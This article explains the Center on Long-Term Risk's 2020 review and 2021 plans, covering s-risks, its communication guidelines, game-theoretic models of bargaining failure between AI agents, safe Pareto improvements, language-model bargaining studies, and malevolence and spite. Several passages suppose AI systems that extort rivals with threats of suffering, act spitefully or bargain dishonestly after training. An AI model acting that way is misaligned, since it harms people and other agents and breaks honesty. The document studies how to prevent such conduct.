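# The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 review and 2021 plans

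## The post, the organisation and the idea of suffering risks

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research group in London that works to reduce suffering risks, or s-risks. These are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Stefan Torges posted CLR's annual report for 2020, *Center on long-term risk* (Torges, 2020), on 8 December 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The report contains a review of the year, plans for 2021 and an appeal for $550,000 in donations.

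The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) named two focus areas for 2021. The main one was cooperation and conflict in the context of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The other was malevolence, which covers sadism, psychopathy and similar traits in people who might gain power, as well as anything like them that could arise in AI systems. In the review half of the post, staff assessed CLR by answering "deliberately vague performance questions" about its capacity, research progress, outreach and organisational health. They took this format from the charity evaluator GiveWell. CLR had no systematic outside assessment of its research at the time and planned to ask experts for one.

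CLR began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), part of a broader charity called the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). EAF worked from Basel and later Berlin, and for years s-risks were one of its many interests. In the forum version of its plans for 2020, EAF listed earlier projects in global health, farm animal welfare, wild animal welfare and fundraising from professional poker players. Its staff had also launched a ballot initiative that led Zurich to raise its development aid from $3 million to $8 million a year.

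By 2019 they were focusing mainly on s-risks from AI. They moved the headquarters to London late that year, hoping to recruit more easily and to work with researchers there and in Oxford. In March 2020 they adopted the name Center on Long-Term Risk for the s-risk work of both bodies. They had come to find FRI's name grandiose, and people easily confused EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

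### What counts as an s-risk

An s-risk can come true without extinction. Humanity could survive, spread to other star systems and put trillions of digital minds to work. If those minds could suffer and most of them did, there would be far more suffering than at any time in history. Extinction can also happen without an s-risk coming true, for example if a painless catastrophe killed everyone tomorrow. Existential risk is a wider category than extinction risk because it also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Simon Knutsson (2019), a former FRI researcher, described s-risks and existential risks as partly overlapping, since some s-risks are existential risks and others are not.

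Defining s-risks only by the amount of suffering is awkward. If people settled a million planets, each with about as much pain as Earth has now, the total would be astronomical, but many would still call that future acceptable. A reader raised a case of this kind when the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) came out in December 2019. EAF was already rethinking the definition, and the version it settled on, which CLR still used in a March 2021 overview, requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. Under that definition, a million planets like Earth don't count as an s-risk if they are what one expected anyway. But the definition also makes it nearly automatic that s-risks matter to anyone who wants to reduce future suffering, so the main questions become how likely they are and whether anybody can do something about them.

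*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), the research agenda, traces s-risks to malevolence, accident and conflict. A sadistic dictator in command of powerful AI would be a case of malevolence. An accident might be a near miss, in which developers get human values almost right in an AI system but the remaining error has terrible results. In a conflict, one party threatens to cause suffering to get its way, and then carries out the threat.

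### The case for working on AI conflict

CLR considers conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected of these sources. Its staff reprinted the argument from the agenda's preface in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020*. The passage is short and leaves some premises unstated. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The future may contain suffering on an astronomical scale.
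2. Transformative AI will do much to settle what the future contains.
3. Threats by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI's help, against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.
4. Few people work on this problem, and work on it can help.

Suffering on a vast scale would require a vast number of beings that can suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says these numbers could come from the settlement of space by biological organisms or digital minds, but acknowledges that it is philosophically controversial whether digital minds could suffer at all. This matters because the scenarios mostly rely on artificial sentience to reach astronomical scale, according to Effective Altruism Foundation staff, who were answering a forum reader's question. The staff also gave some credence to routes that nobody has thought of.

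The future can carry a risk of catastrophe and still be good on balance. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive on empirical grounds. Although they were raising money for s-risk work, they conceded that the best case for it therefore rests on fairly strong moral assumptions or on neglectedness.

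CLR suggested to donors that the premise about AI requires only a probability of at least 5–10% for TAI within 20 years, because the stakes are so large.

The premise about threats is the distinctive one. If an AI system cares about preventing suffering, a rival can demand its resources and threaten to create minds that suffer if it refuses. The rival chooses this threat because the other system cares about suffering, and need not enjoy suffering itself. If the system refuses and the rival has committed itself to carrying out the threat, the suffering happens, even though a deal could have left both better off.

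In the preface Clifton pointed to the Cold War as proof that strategic threats can endanger civilisation, though neither superpower ever carried out its nuclear threat. In the March 2021 overview Clifton listed several ways in which intelligent agents can end up in a fight that leaves both worse off, and concluded that intelligence may not be enough to avoid one. But Clifton also noted that "some very smart people disagree", left the thorough argument for another occasion, and assumed for the rest of the piece that the chance of such conflict was high enough to worry about. These short statements of the case therefore give rather little argument for its most important premise. An early reader of the agenda offered some support by elimination, on the grounds that an AI system indifferent to people might well kill them but would have no obvious reason to make them suffer unless it wanted to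 extort something.

CLR had a stronger case that the problem was neglected. Clifton knew of very little technical work outside CLR on preventing the kinds of AI failure that lead to great suffering, although other groups had begun to publish agendas on cooperation between AI systems. Clifton also argued that the problem was tractable, because it should be easier to prevent catastrophic conflict alone than to prevent it and also get everything else people want from AI. But general work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, might be the quickest way to achieve the narrower aim too. It may also be harder to keep an already misaligned system out of catastrophic conflict than to prevent the misalignment. The case for the work therefore rests mostly on the value of finding out whether the problem is tractable, since hardly anyone had tried.

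Clifton also saw two reasons not to leave the whole problem to later, smarter systems. Alignment may fail before people have aligned AI assistants to help them, and even if it succeeds, the early systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors and could lock in bad habits in the process. Clifton still granted that later systems would presumably be good at cooperating, since cooperation is useful to almost any agent, and that people with aligned assistants will be better placed to work on the problem.

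### Whether the case needs suffering-focused ethics

CLR's outlook draws on suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness. Larks, who reviewed AI safety organisations every year to help donors choose between them, called this "a quite misguided view" in the 2020 review, though one that CLR seemed to approach thoughtfully, and repeated the sentence in 2021. Larks's remarks on the research were more mixed. In 2020 Larks credited Clifton with a useful point about how mistaken beliefs can push AI systems into conflict, and described the report on malevolent actors as a detailed treatment of a subject Larks had not seen much before. A year later, Larks responded to a proposal for owners to reshape the incentives of their AI delegates by wondering whether owners competent enough to do this would need delegates at all.

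Larks's objection to the ethics concerns how much s-risks matter, and leaves the claims about AI conflict untouched. CLR had in any case not made suffering-focused ethics a condition of support. In its plans for 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk recommended itself to donors who wanted to improve the long-term future and had some confidence in CLR's strategy, provided they also accepted at least one of the following:

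- some form of suffering-focused ethics deserves significant credence;
- s-risks are not unlikely compared with very positive futures;
- s-risk work is particularly neglected and reasonably tractable.

It referred everyone else to the donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them decides where it goes, or to EA Funds, which makes grants on donors' behalf. Larks could in principle have qualified on neglectedness alone.

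In March 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk made the broader claim that more cooperative AI systems are "robustly valuable for everybody" with an interest in the long-run future. Conflict between AI systems could cause human extinction, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. This is plausible, but it does not settle what a donor should fund next. Clifton admitted in the same overview that the work is more clearly important to people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Someone with more conventional views can agree that AI conflict would be terrible and still prefer to fund research on AI systems that do not care about people. One reviewer of the agenda took this view, judging indifference more likely than conflict and easier to address with technical work.

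### The communication guidelines

Someone who reads about s-risks may conclude that the future holds more suffering than happiness, infer that human extinction would be good, and act on that belief. In March 2019, Vollmer and colleagues, all staff of EAF and FRI, first drafted guidelines to prevent this. They worried about people who expect a bad future, maximise expected value by their own judgment regardless of what others think, and take such ideas literally enough to act on them. Taking ideas seriously was too central to effective altruism for the staff to discourage, and they already argued against acting alone, so they asked people to do less to promote pessimism about the future.

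In practice they wanted writers to discuss ways of reducing s-risks without dwelling on how bad the future could be. Anyone determined to write about the more fundamental questions should go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the best opposing arguments. Writers who could not reconcile cooperation with honesty should put honesty first.

Nick Beckstead wrote a counterpart for other longtermists, people who give priority to the long-term future. He was then a program officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of effective altruist work. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked these longtermists to acknowledge that the future might contain great suffering even if humanity survives. He also asked them to flag assumptions that suffering-focused readers reject, such as the high value of bringing many happy generations into existence.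 The endorsers included Open Philanthropy, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2020 thought the trade was one-sided, because people who weigh happiness and suffering equally already regard s-risks as terrible and give up little by mentioning them, while suffering-focused writers had to undermine their own views. The foundation's staff replied that both documents make similar requests, that balanced writing is more persuasive, and that most feedback had been favourable. The commenter was partly persuaded. The texts partly support the complaint. Beckstead recommended discussing remedies for astronomical harms only where writers felt comfortable doing so and had a receptive audience, whereas Vollmer and colleagues meant their advice for all public communication, including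 scholarly papers.

Knutsson made a more serious complaint. In July 2019 Torges showed Knutsson the two documents, neither of which was public. That month Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million, and Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. Torges also asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that criticised views like those Beckstead had defended. A journal had already accepted the paper. Knutsson asked both organisations whether the grant had come with conditions on what EAF could say, but neither answered.

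The evidence consists of the timing and one person's account of private conversations, and Knutsson said he was not accusing EAF's staff of malice. The guidelines clearly had some link to money, because the Center on Long-Term Risk itself wrote that it expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and cited the Open Philanthropy grant in that connection. It is still unknown whether the guidelines were a condition of the grant. CLR conceded that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner, and EAF put both documents online after the criticism.

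CLR had promised to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020, but in the December post it put this off by a few months. According to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, staff then spoke to Open Philanthropy and extended their commitment until at least the end of 2022, with a more thorough review to follow. They added that it is hard to give the public an informative account of their progress because they think raising the salience of s-risks could be harmful and they leave much of their research unpublished.

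The 2020 post caused no dispute. A stored copy shows 87 points, the forum's tally of votes. Readers left three short comments: good wishes, a question about funding and an answer to it. A post against strong longtermism a week later got 68 points but 79 comments.

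## How AI systems could fail to reach a deal

CLR had chosen conflict as its main focus, so it needed an account of how conflict could arise between capable AI systems. Jesse Clifton gave one in April 2020 in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. Clifton set aside the usual alignment problem by assuming that each agent pursues exactly the values of its principal, the developer or owner it acts for. Any disaster in the model therefore comes from how the agents interact, and a developer cannot rule it out by testing one agent alone.

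In Clifton's learning game the players are the principals. Each makes a single move, at the same time as the others: it chooses a learning algorithm, σᵢ, which turns everything the agent has observed so far into its next action. The agents then act for the rest of time. The payoff to principal i, Vᵢ(σ), is its long-run reward when the whole set of algorithms σ is running, with later rewards counting for less. The set is a learning equilibrium if no principal could gain by switching its own algorithm while the others kept theirs:

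Vᵢ(σ) ≥ Vᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every principal i and every alternative σ′ᵢ.

Clifton wanted developers to choose algorithms that form a Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard notion of a stable outcome, and that also score well on a welfare function. A welfare function rates outcomes by total payoff, fairness or a mixture of the two. Such an agreement would be self-enforcing, since no developer could gain by breaking it alone. But developers would have to agree on which equilibrium to aim for and what their agents should believe about each other.

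### Choosing between equilibria

In the game of Chicken, each of two players can yield (C) or dare (D), and both do terribly if both dare. Clifton used a lopsided version. The averages in the post imply that player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2 if only player 2 dares, and that player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1 if only player 1 dares.

If they play repeatedly, many arrangements are stable. The folk theorems, a family of results about repeated games, imply that the players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives player 1 at least −1.5 and player 2 at least −1, the amounts each can secure without the other's help. They do this by following a schedule and punishing any departure from it with a long run of D.

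Taking turns looks fair, and it gives player 1 an average of (−1.5 + 5)/2 = 1.75 and player 2 an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Equal payoffs also look fair, but they require player 2 to win more often. Playing twelve rounds of (C,D) for every seven of (D,C) gives each player an average of 17/19, or about 0.9. Player 2 might hold out for even more, because it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it.

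Now suppose that one team trains player 1 to take turns, while another trains player 2 to equalise payoffs. Each agent does well with partners from its own team. When they meet, player 1 dares in half the rounds and player 2 in 12 of every 19. Those shares add up to more than one, so both must dare at once in at least 5 of every 38 rounds. Each agent may also take the other's unexpected dare for a breach and start punishing it. This is the equilibrium selection problem, in which both agents play equilibrium strategies, but from different equilibria, and the outcome can be as bad as the game's payoffs allow.

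### Misjudged threats

Agents also have private information, such as whether they have bound themselves to carry out a threat. The standard theory of such games assumes that all players have a common prior, the same starting probabilities about what the others know or can do. Clifton saw no reason to expect this of agents from different developers. Many priors may be reasonable, especially if an agent's "beliefs" are a complicated property of a neural network. Agents' private information is also hard for others to learn from observation. The prior selection problem is that agents with different priors can then end up in conflict by mistake.

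Clifton's example has a threatener, which may or may not be able to commit itself, and a target. Write p for the target's credence that the threatener is committed. If the target refuses, it suffers the threat with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, so it gives in when

V(give in) > p × V(carry out).

Both values are negative for the target, so the condition amounts to p > V(give in)/V(carry out). A threatener that can commit will do so only if it expects the target to give in, so its estimate of p must be above this ratio. It then carries out the threat if the target's actual credence is below the ratio.

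Suppose the target loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. The threshold for giving in is then a credence of 0.2 that the threat will be carried out. The threatener estimates the target's credence at 0.5, so it expects the target to give in and commits to the threat. But the target's credence is actually 0.1, so it expects to lose 1 on average by refusing, which is better than a certain loss of 2. The target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and both get their worst outcome even though neither miscalculated.

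With a common prior of 0.1, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and made no commitment, and with one of 0.5, the target would have given in. The threatener never carries out the threat when both agents share a prior, but at 0.5 the target still pays 2 to an extortionist. A target therefore has reason to understate its credence, and Clifton noted that agents could not simply report their credences and average them. Developers might instead agree on a formula for how well a credence fits the evidence both agents have seen, and use it to set the common prior.

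### Coordination between developers

Clifton's remedy was for developers to coordinate, and the post described three levels of ambition:

- They could build a single agent together, which would leave nobody to bargain with.
- They could build separate agents but choose the designs jointly, so that the agents form an equilibrium that does well by an agreed welfare function.
- They could agree only on procedures for the most dangerous encounters, covering how agents choose between possible deals and how they arrive at a common prior.

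Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, preferred a simpler explanation, that an agent's best action depends heavily on who its partner is, which the agent may not know. He worried that talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that work only for perfectly rational agents. He also argued that if developers could coordinate closely enough for each agent to know exactly whom it faced, they could just deploy one agent.

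Clifton agreed that agents may not know their partners, but replied that developers can address this by agreeing on the features of their agents that matter for bargaining. Even perfectly rational agents would need this, because no strategy is best regardless of what the other players do. According to the post, it was also unclear how likely developers were to build a single agent. Another commenter added that developers might agree on some general rules even if they could not settle every possible encounter in advance. That seems the best defence of the third option, which requires much less than a merger. It does not resolve Shah's worry about practicality, though, and Clifton did not yet call the work practical.

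By March 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk had a candidate procedure called collaborative game specification. Agents would agree on an explicit model of their situation, including the priors, and then look for a deal within that model. This could remove dangerous differences in belief, but it would not stop agents from making incompatible commitments.

### Trained agents with different standards

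In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, including Clifton, looked for the equilibrium selection problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), where several agents learn from rewards while they interact. Much of the earlier work on cooperation in MARL had used games like the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which have only one obvious way to cooperate. The team added games with several ways to cooperate.

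In the simplest example, two players each choose B or S and get nothing unless they match. Matching on B gives one player 4 and the other 1, while matching on S gives each player 2. B has the higher total, and S is better for the worse-off player. A third reasonable standard is the product of the players' average payoffs, which is highest when they choose between B and S by a shared coin toss (3 × 1.5 = 4.5).

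The researchers compared agents from separate training runs with agents that had learned together. The separately trained agents represented AI systems built by developers who had never consulted each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they typically still cooperated. In the games with several cooperative outcomes, their performance fell mildly when they had the same standard and sharply when they had different ones.

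One of the algorithms, LOLA, makes each agent take account of how its partner learns. The researchers gave it no standard of fairness, but separate runs of the B-or-S game settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. This is good evidence for Clifton's argument because the researchers had not built in the disagreement.

For the other algorithm, they did build in different standards. Some agents aimed for the highest total payoff, others for a high total with a penalty for inequality. The agents collected coins in a grid world, and they could only pick up some of the coins together. A score of 0 means that cooperation broke down, and 1 means the best possible result by one of the standards. Two agents that cared only about the total scored 0.82, and two that also disliked inequality scored 0.95. One mixed pairing scored only 0.12, but the score was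 0.92 when the players swapped standards, so different standards don't always lead to failure. The shared coins favour one player, so the low score is probably because the other player took extra coins to even things up and its partner, which cared only about the total, punished this as cheating.

The team then built agents that accept either standard. When such an agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again at random from the standards it accepts instead of punishing. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the other flexible raised it to 0.91. But a flexible agent ends up following an inflexible partner's standard, which gives developers a reason to build inflexible agents. Stastny and colleagues argued that this tradeoff persists even if the agents can communicate. Their agents also knew each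 other's rewards, a large advantage that real negotiators may lack.

### Safe Pareto improvements

CLR's other main approach is to limit the harm if bargaining fails. It grew out of surrogate goals, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed at CLR. An owner gives an agent an extra goal, such as that nobody should press a certain harmless button, and the agent treats threats against the button just as it treats threats against what the owner really values. A blackmailer is then as likely to succeed by threatening to press the button as by threatening what the owner values. If the agent refuses, the blackmailer carries out the threat by pressing the button, which hurts nobody.

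*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed a general theory of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the instructions given to delegates that leave no principal worse off, however the delegates would have played the original game. In the paper's main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert with oil under it, and each leaves the decision to a commission. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to arm. Since an armed country can invade an unarmed one, both commissions will arm, and if both also demand the desert, there is war. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each makes a demand with probability 1/4, so the probability of war is 1/16.

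The two countries can do better by telling their commissions to send a leader without an army and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war.

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions now use | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
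| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands, but conflicting demands now do no damage. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other country giving a matching one, because otherwise its rival could arm and invade.

The argument assumes that delegates avoid any option that does worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The countries do not need to predict what the commissions will do. This partly answers Larks's doubt about whether such owners need delegates, because the owners only have to copy a game's payoffs, which is much easier than working out how to play it.

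Safe Pareto improvements also help where an ordinary contract would not. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) pointed out that two players in Chicken may each expect to dare while the other yields. Neither would then accept a coin toss to decide who yields, even if both could make binding promises. In one of their examples, side payments let the players switch to a game with the same structure in which each loses 2 instead of 9 if they clash, and no outcome is worse for either player than before. In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements available much more often than earlier methods had.

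It is less clear that each party would want to take part. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledged that an agent might demand more once it knows that conflict will do little damage, and that parties might insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and colleagues (2024) studied programs that keep their original demands but renegotiate if those demands would clash, and found conditions under which each agent would choose to use such a program. The conditions include assumptions about what agents believe, and each agent must be able to verify how the other would have acted in other circumstances.

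CLR expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks early decisions might prevent this. Two systems could each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before finding out that the other had done the same. Or developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

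### Bargaining between language models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 only partly support the worry. Language-model agents miss deals that would benefit both sides, but they often seem to be poor negotiators rather than good ones with incompatible ideas of fairness.

In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), all 135 simulated negotiations between models with their built-in reasoning switched on ended without agreement. Under the same rules, 141 of 180 runs reached a negotiated end when a component called a ledger was added, so the situations did not prevent a deal. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports 330 failures in 1,080 trials. Agreement was generally more common when the agents had fairness-oriented objectives than when both were aggressive. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes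 models as cautious negotiators that accept most offers. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), agents reached agreement easily, though rarely on terms both efficient and fair.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) is a closer test of equilibrium selection. It pairs different models in Battle of the Sexes, a game much like the choice between B and S. In eleven of twelve pairings, the models settled mostly or entirely on the option that favoured the first player, whichever model that was. That option was also listed first, so the models may simply have picked the first label. Either way, they coordinated through a shared habit that put the second player at a disadvantage. Pairings that included a small model did not coordinate in this way.

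Shared habits can also be wasteful. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents asked for equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. Nearly half of those rounds ended with a worse result than the agents could have reached, because their projects had different needs.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents modelled these preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals for themselves. This counts only weakly against Shah's diagnosis, since an agent can know what its partner wants without knowing how it will bargain. Training may add another problem. According to *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models trained to maximise their own gains bargained harder and became less honest. Such dishonesty would make it harder for agents to agree on a common prior.

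*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make models respond the same way to two kinds of threat. In its 101 scenarios, someone threatens either to harm the user or to burn an equal sum of their own money. A simple prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked well, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a money-burning threat, translates it into an ordinary one and responds to the translation in a fresh context. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour.

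The result shows that developers can give a language model something like a surrogate goal, but not that a threatener would go along with it, since the models played only the target and could only give in or refuse. The models were also old; the newest were versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In early trials, some models tended never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. The researchers had to rewrite the prompts before they could test surrogate goals.

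## Malevolent people and AI systems that want to cause suffering

CLR's second focus area, malevolence, grew out of *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, a forum post from April 2020. In it, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that some of history's worst dictators shared a set of personality traits, and that people with these traits could do far more harm with advanced technology. CLR funded Althaus's work on the post. Baumann was at the Center for Reducing Suffering, another s-risk group.

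Althaus and Baumann defined malevolence by four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own ends. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy inflicting pain. The traits tend to occur together, which suggests a common core. Mild forms are widespread, so Althaus and Baumann reserved the word "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of the traits.

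Existing tests are poor at finding the people Althaus and Baumann worried about most, those who are cruel and manipulative but have good self-control. They thought such people were probably more dangerous than impulsive psychopaths, since people with self-control can avoid detection and pass for selfless leaders. A widely used checklist for psychopathy counts impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals as well as cruelty and manipulativeness. Impulsive psychopaths often end up in prison, where researchers can study them.

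### The argument and its critics

The argument has four premises: malevolent people are unusually likely to gain power, they do more harm in power than other leaders would, advanced technology could make that harm far worse and permanent, and something can be done to keep them out of power. Readers of the post criticized all four.

Althaus and Baumann gave two reasons to expect malevolent people to gain power. Narcissists and Machiavellians want power more than most people do, and ruthlessness helps them get it, especially in unstable countries, where anyone reluctant to betray or kill is at a disadvantage. One commenter calculated that if personality had no effect on who rules, the chance that Hitler, Stalin and Mao would all come from the most malevolent 1% of people would be one in a million. Another reader replied that unstable politics might favour such people heavily. If each of them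 were 99 times as likely as anyone else to take over, they would rule half of all unstable countries. The first commenter thought a factor of 99 was very strong. With a factor of 9, their share would be only about 8%. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement of the factor, and Althaus and Baumann wrote only that malevolent people "might even be overrepresented" among leaders.

The premise about harm drew the most detailed objection. A commenter argued that institutions explain what dictators do better than personality does. Dictators stay in power by rewarding a small group of generals or officials, and many purge their officers to prevent coups. The commenter added that torture is more common in dictatorships that allow several parties than in those that allow none, which is odd if torture mainly reflects the ruler's cruelty. But the difference is small, about 0.3 standard deviations. In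 data on 109 dictatorships from 1985 to 1996, the average torture score was 3.1 with parties and 2.8 without. The commenter accepted that personality could still matter a lot.

Althaus and Baumann had partly anticipated the objection, noting that Khrushchev and Gorbachev shared much of Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. They also admitted that historians may be quicker to see malevolence in leaders who did great harm, which would exaggerate the link between the two. The examples support the modest claim that personality matters in autocracies, which is enough for their argument.

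To illustrate the premise about technology, they asked readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient AI and the ability to live forever by uploading their minds to computers, with nobody left to restrain them. In less extreme cases, a malevolent developer might ignore warning signs while building a powerful AI system, or be quicker to make threats.

It is less clear that such a ruler would want suffering. A reader doubted that the dictators were sadists, because someone with no empathy can kill millions just to stay in power. A merely callous ruler would have little reason to keep causing suffering once all rivals were gone. Althaus agreed that sadism might be no worse than the other traits, and guessed that Hitler and Stalin were more Machiavellian and narcissistic than sadistic. This concession weakens the case for working on malevolence, and it does so more for a group focused on s-risks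 than for people who mainly fear extinction or permanent dictatorship.

But people can want others to suffer without enjoying it, if they think the victims deserve it. *What is malevolence*, a later forum post, adds vengefulness and spitefulness to the relevant traits, and notes that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions. In a pilot survey that Althaus later described, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish sinners. This suggests that the wish for extreme punishment is not confined to a few sadists, though people who agree with such a statement in a survey may be far from acting on it.

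### Keeping malevolent people out of power

Althaus and Baumann put much of their hope in tests that people cannot easily cheat. These might draw on the opinions of former colleagues, or on brain scans that detect pleasure at seeing someone in pain. Organisations could then screen candidates for very powerful posts, much as governments do for security clearances. They also favoured political stability, less combative politics and, because dark traits are more common among men, more women in leadership.

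Other proposals depended on future technology. If scientists learn to copy human brains onto computers, they should screen the first people they copy. AI developers should also screen anyone whose feedback shapes a very powerful system. And if parents begin to select embryos for other traits, they could also avoid embryos with genetic scores for dark traits in the top 1%. Althaus and Baumann did not advocate genetic enhancement as such. They warned that a regime might use it to breed out rebelliousness, and thought it too early to campaign publicly for selection against malevolence.

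One reader observed that organisations can already test for psychopathy but don't. A cunning candidate would lie or refuse the test, and nobody can make politicians take one before an election. Althaus replied that at least 5,000 companies used honesty tests in 1984, and that employers gave about 1.7 million lie-detector tests in 1985, before the practice became illegal in 1988. Employers used both kinds of test even though people can cheat on them. So employers will screen staff if the law lets them, but this does little to address the problem with elections, where the stakes are highest.

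Several readers feared witch hunts, in which malevolent politicians would label their opponents malevolent. Althaus wanted test results kept private and used to bar people only from highly influential positions. He later grew more pessimistic about technological remedies and more hopeful about investigative journalism and support for whistleblowers. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours rates the whole area "sometimes recommended", with fewer known opportunities than the charity's top problems.

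### AI systems with a preference for suffering

Althaus and Baumann also suggested that AI systems could develop something like malevolence with no malevolent person involved. Sadism and psychopathy presumably evolved because they were useful to some of our ancestors, and similar tendencies might be useful to an AI system during training. By the end of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk was investigating internally how "preferences to create suffering" could arise in transformative AI.

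An AI system can cause suffering without wanting it for its own sake. For example, a system might run billions of digital workers that suffer because they get a job done with the fewest resources. It is indifferent to their suffering, and would switch to workers that felt nothing if they were just as efficient. A system that threatens to cause suffering has no reason to carry out the threat if its rival gives in. But a system that has already won, and still spends resources on tormenting copies of its defeated rival, wants the suffering for its own sake. It would not stop in response to concessions or a more efficient, painless alternative.

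For 2021, CLR planned to compare this area with its other work, publish an introduction to the AI version of the problem, and perhaps make a few grants to experts. In CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, senior staff reported less progress on malevolence than they had hoped for, because a key staff member was ill for most of the year. The review lists twelve staff publications, none of them about malevolence, and does not rank the area against the others. The lead researchers' priorities for 2022 included the related question of how AI systems might acquire preferences that make conflict more likely.

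### Spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), is the closest thing to the promised introduction. It defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This differs from wanting to cause suffering. An AI system that destroyed a monument just because a rival treasured it would be spiteful even if the rival could not feel pain. Spite includes vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups, but not punishment that an agent uses only to deter others.

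Spite makes conflict more attractive. Suppose a fight would leave an agent 2 units worse off than a peaceful deal, and its rival 6 units worse off. A purely selfish agent takes the deal. An agent that values each unit of its rival's loss at half a unit of its own gain prefers to fight, because 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1. Any value above a third of a unit would be enough here.

Macé and colleagues saw several ways training might produce spite. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, an agent can succeed by harming the others. A reputation for spite can also help an agent, because others give in more readily to an agent that seems willing to accept harm in a fight. An AI system that learns from people may copy their habit of retaliating even when they gain nothing by it.

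A sensible policy may also generalise badly. For example, agents might learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone during training, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness. The agents may then be extremely vengeful in the real world.

The proposed ways to counter these mechanisms are to judge agents by their own scores instead of their rank, use fewer games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, remove spiteful examples from human data, and search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour in order to penalise it. To do this without reducing their systems' capabilities or leaving them unable to punish real wrongdoing, developers would need tests that can tell spite from justified deterrence.

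In the 2023 review, Clifton wrote that the main reason for this work is that developers who fail to align an AI system might still be able to influence its character in a coarse way, and so make outcomes worse than extinction less likely.

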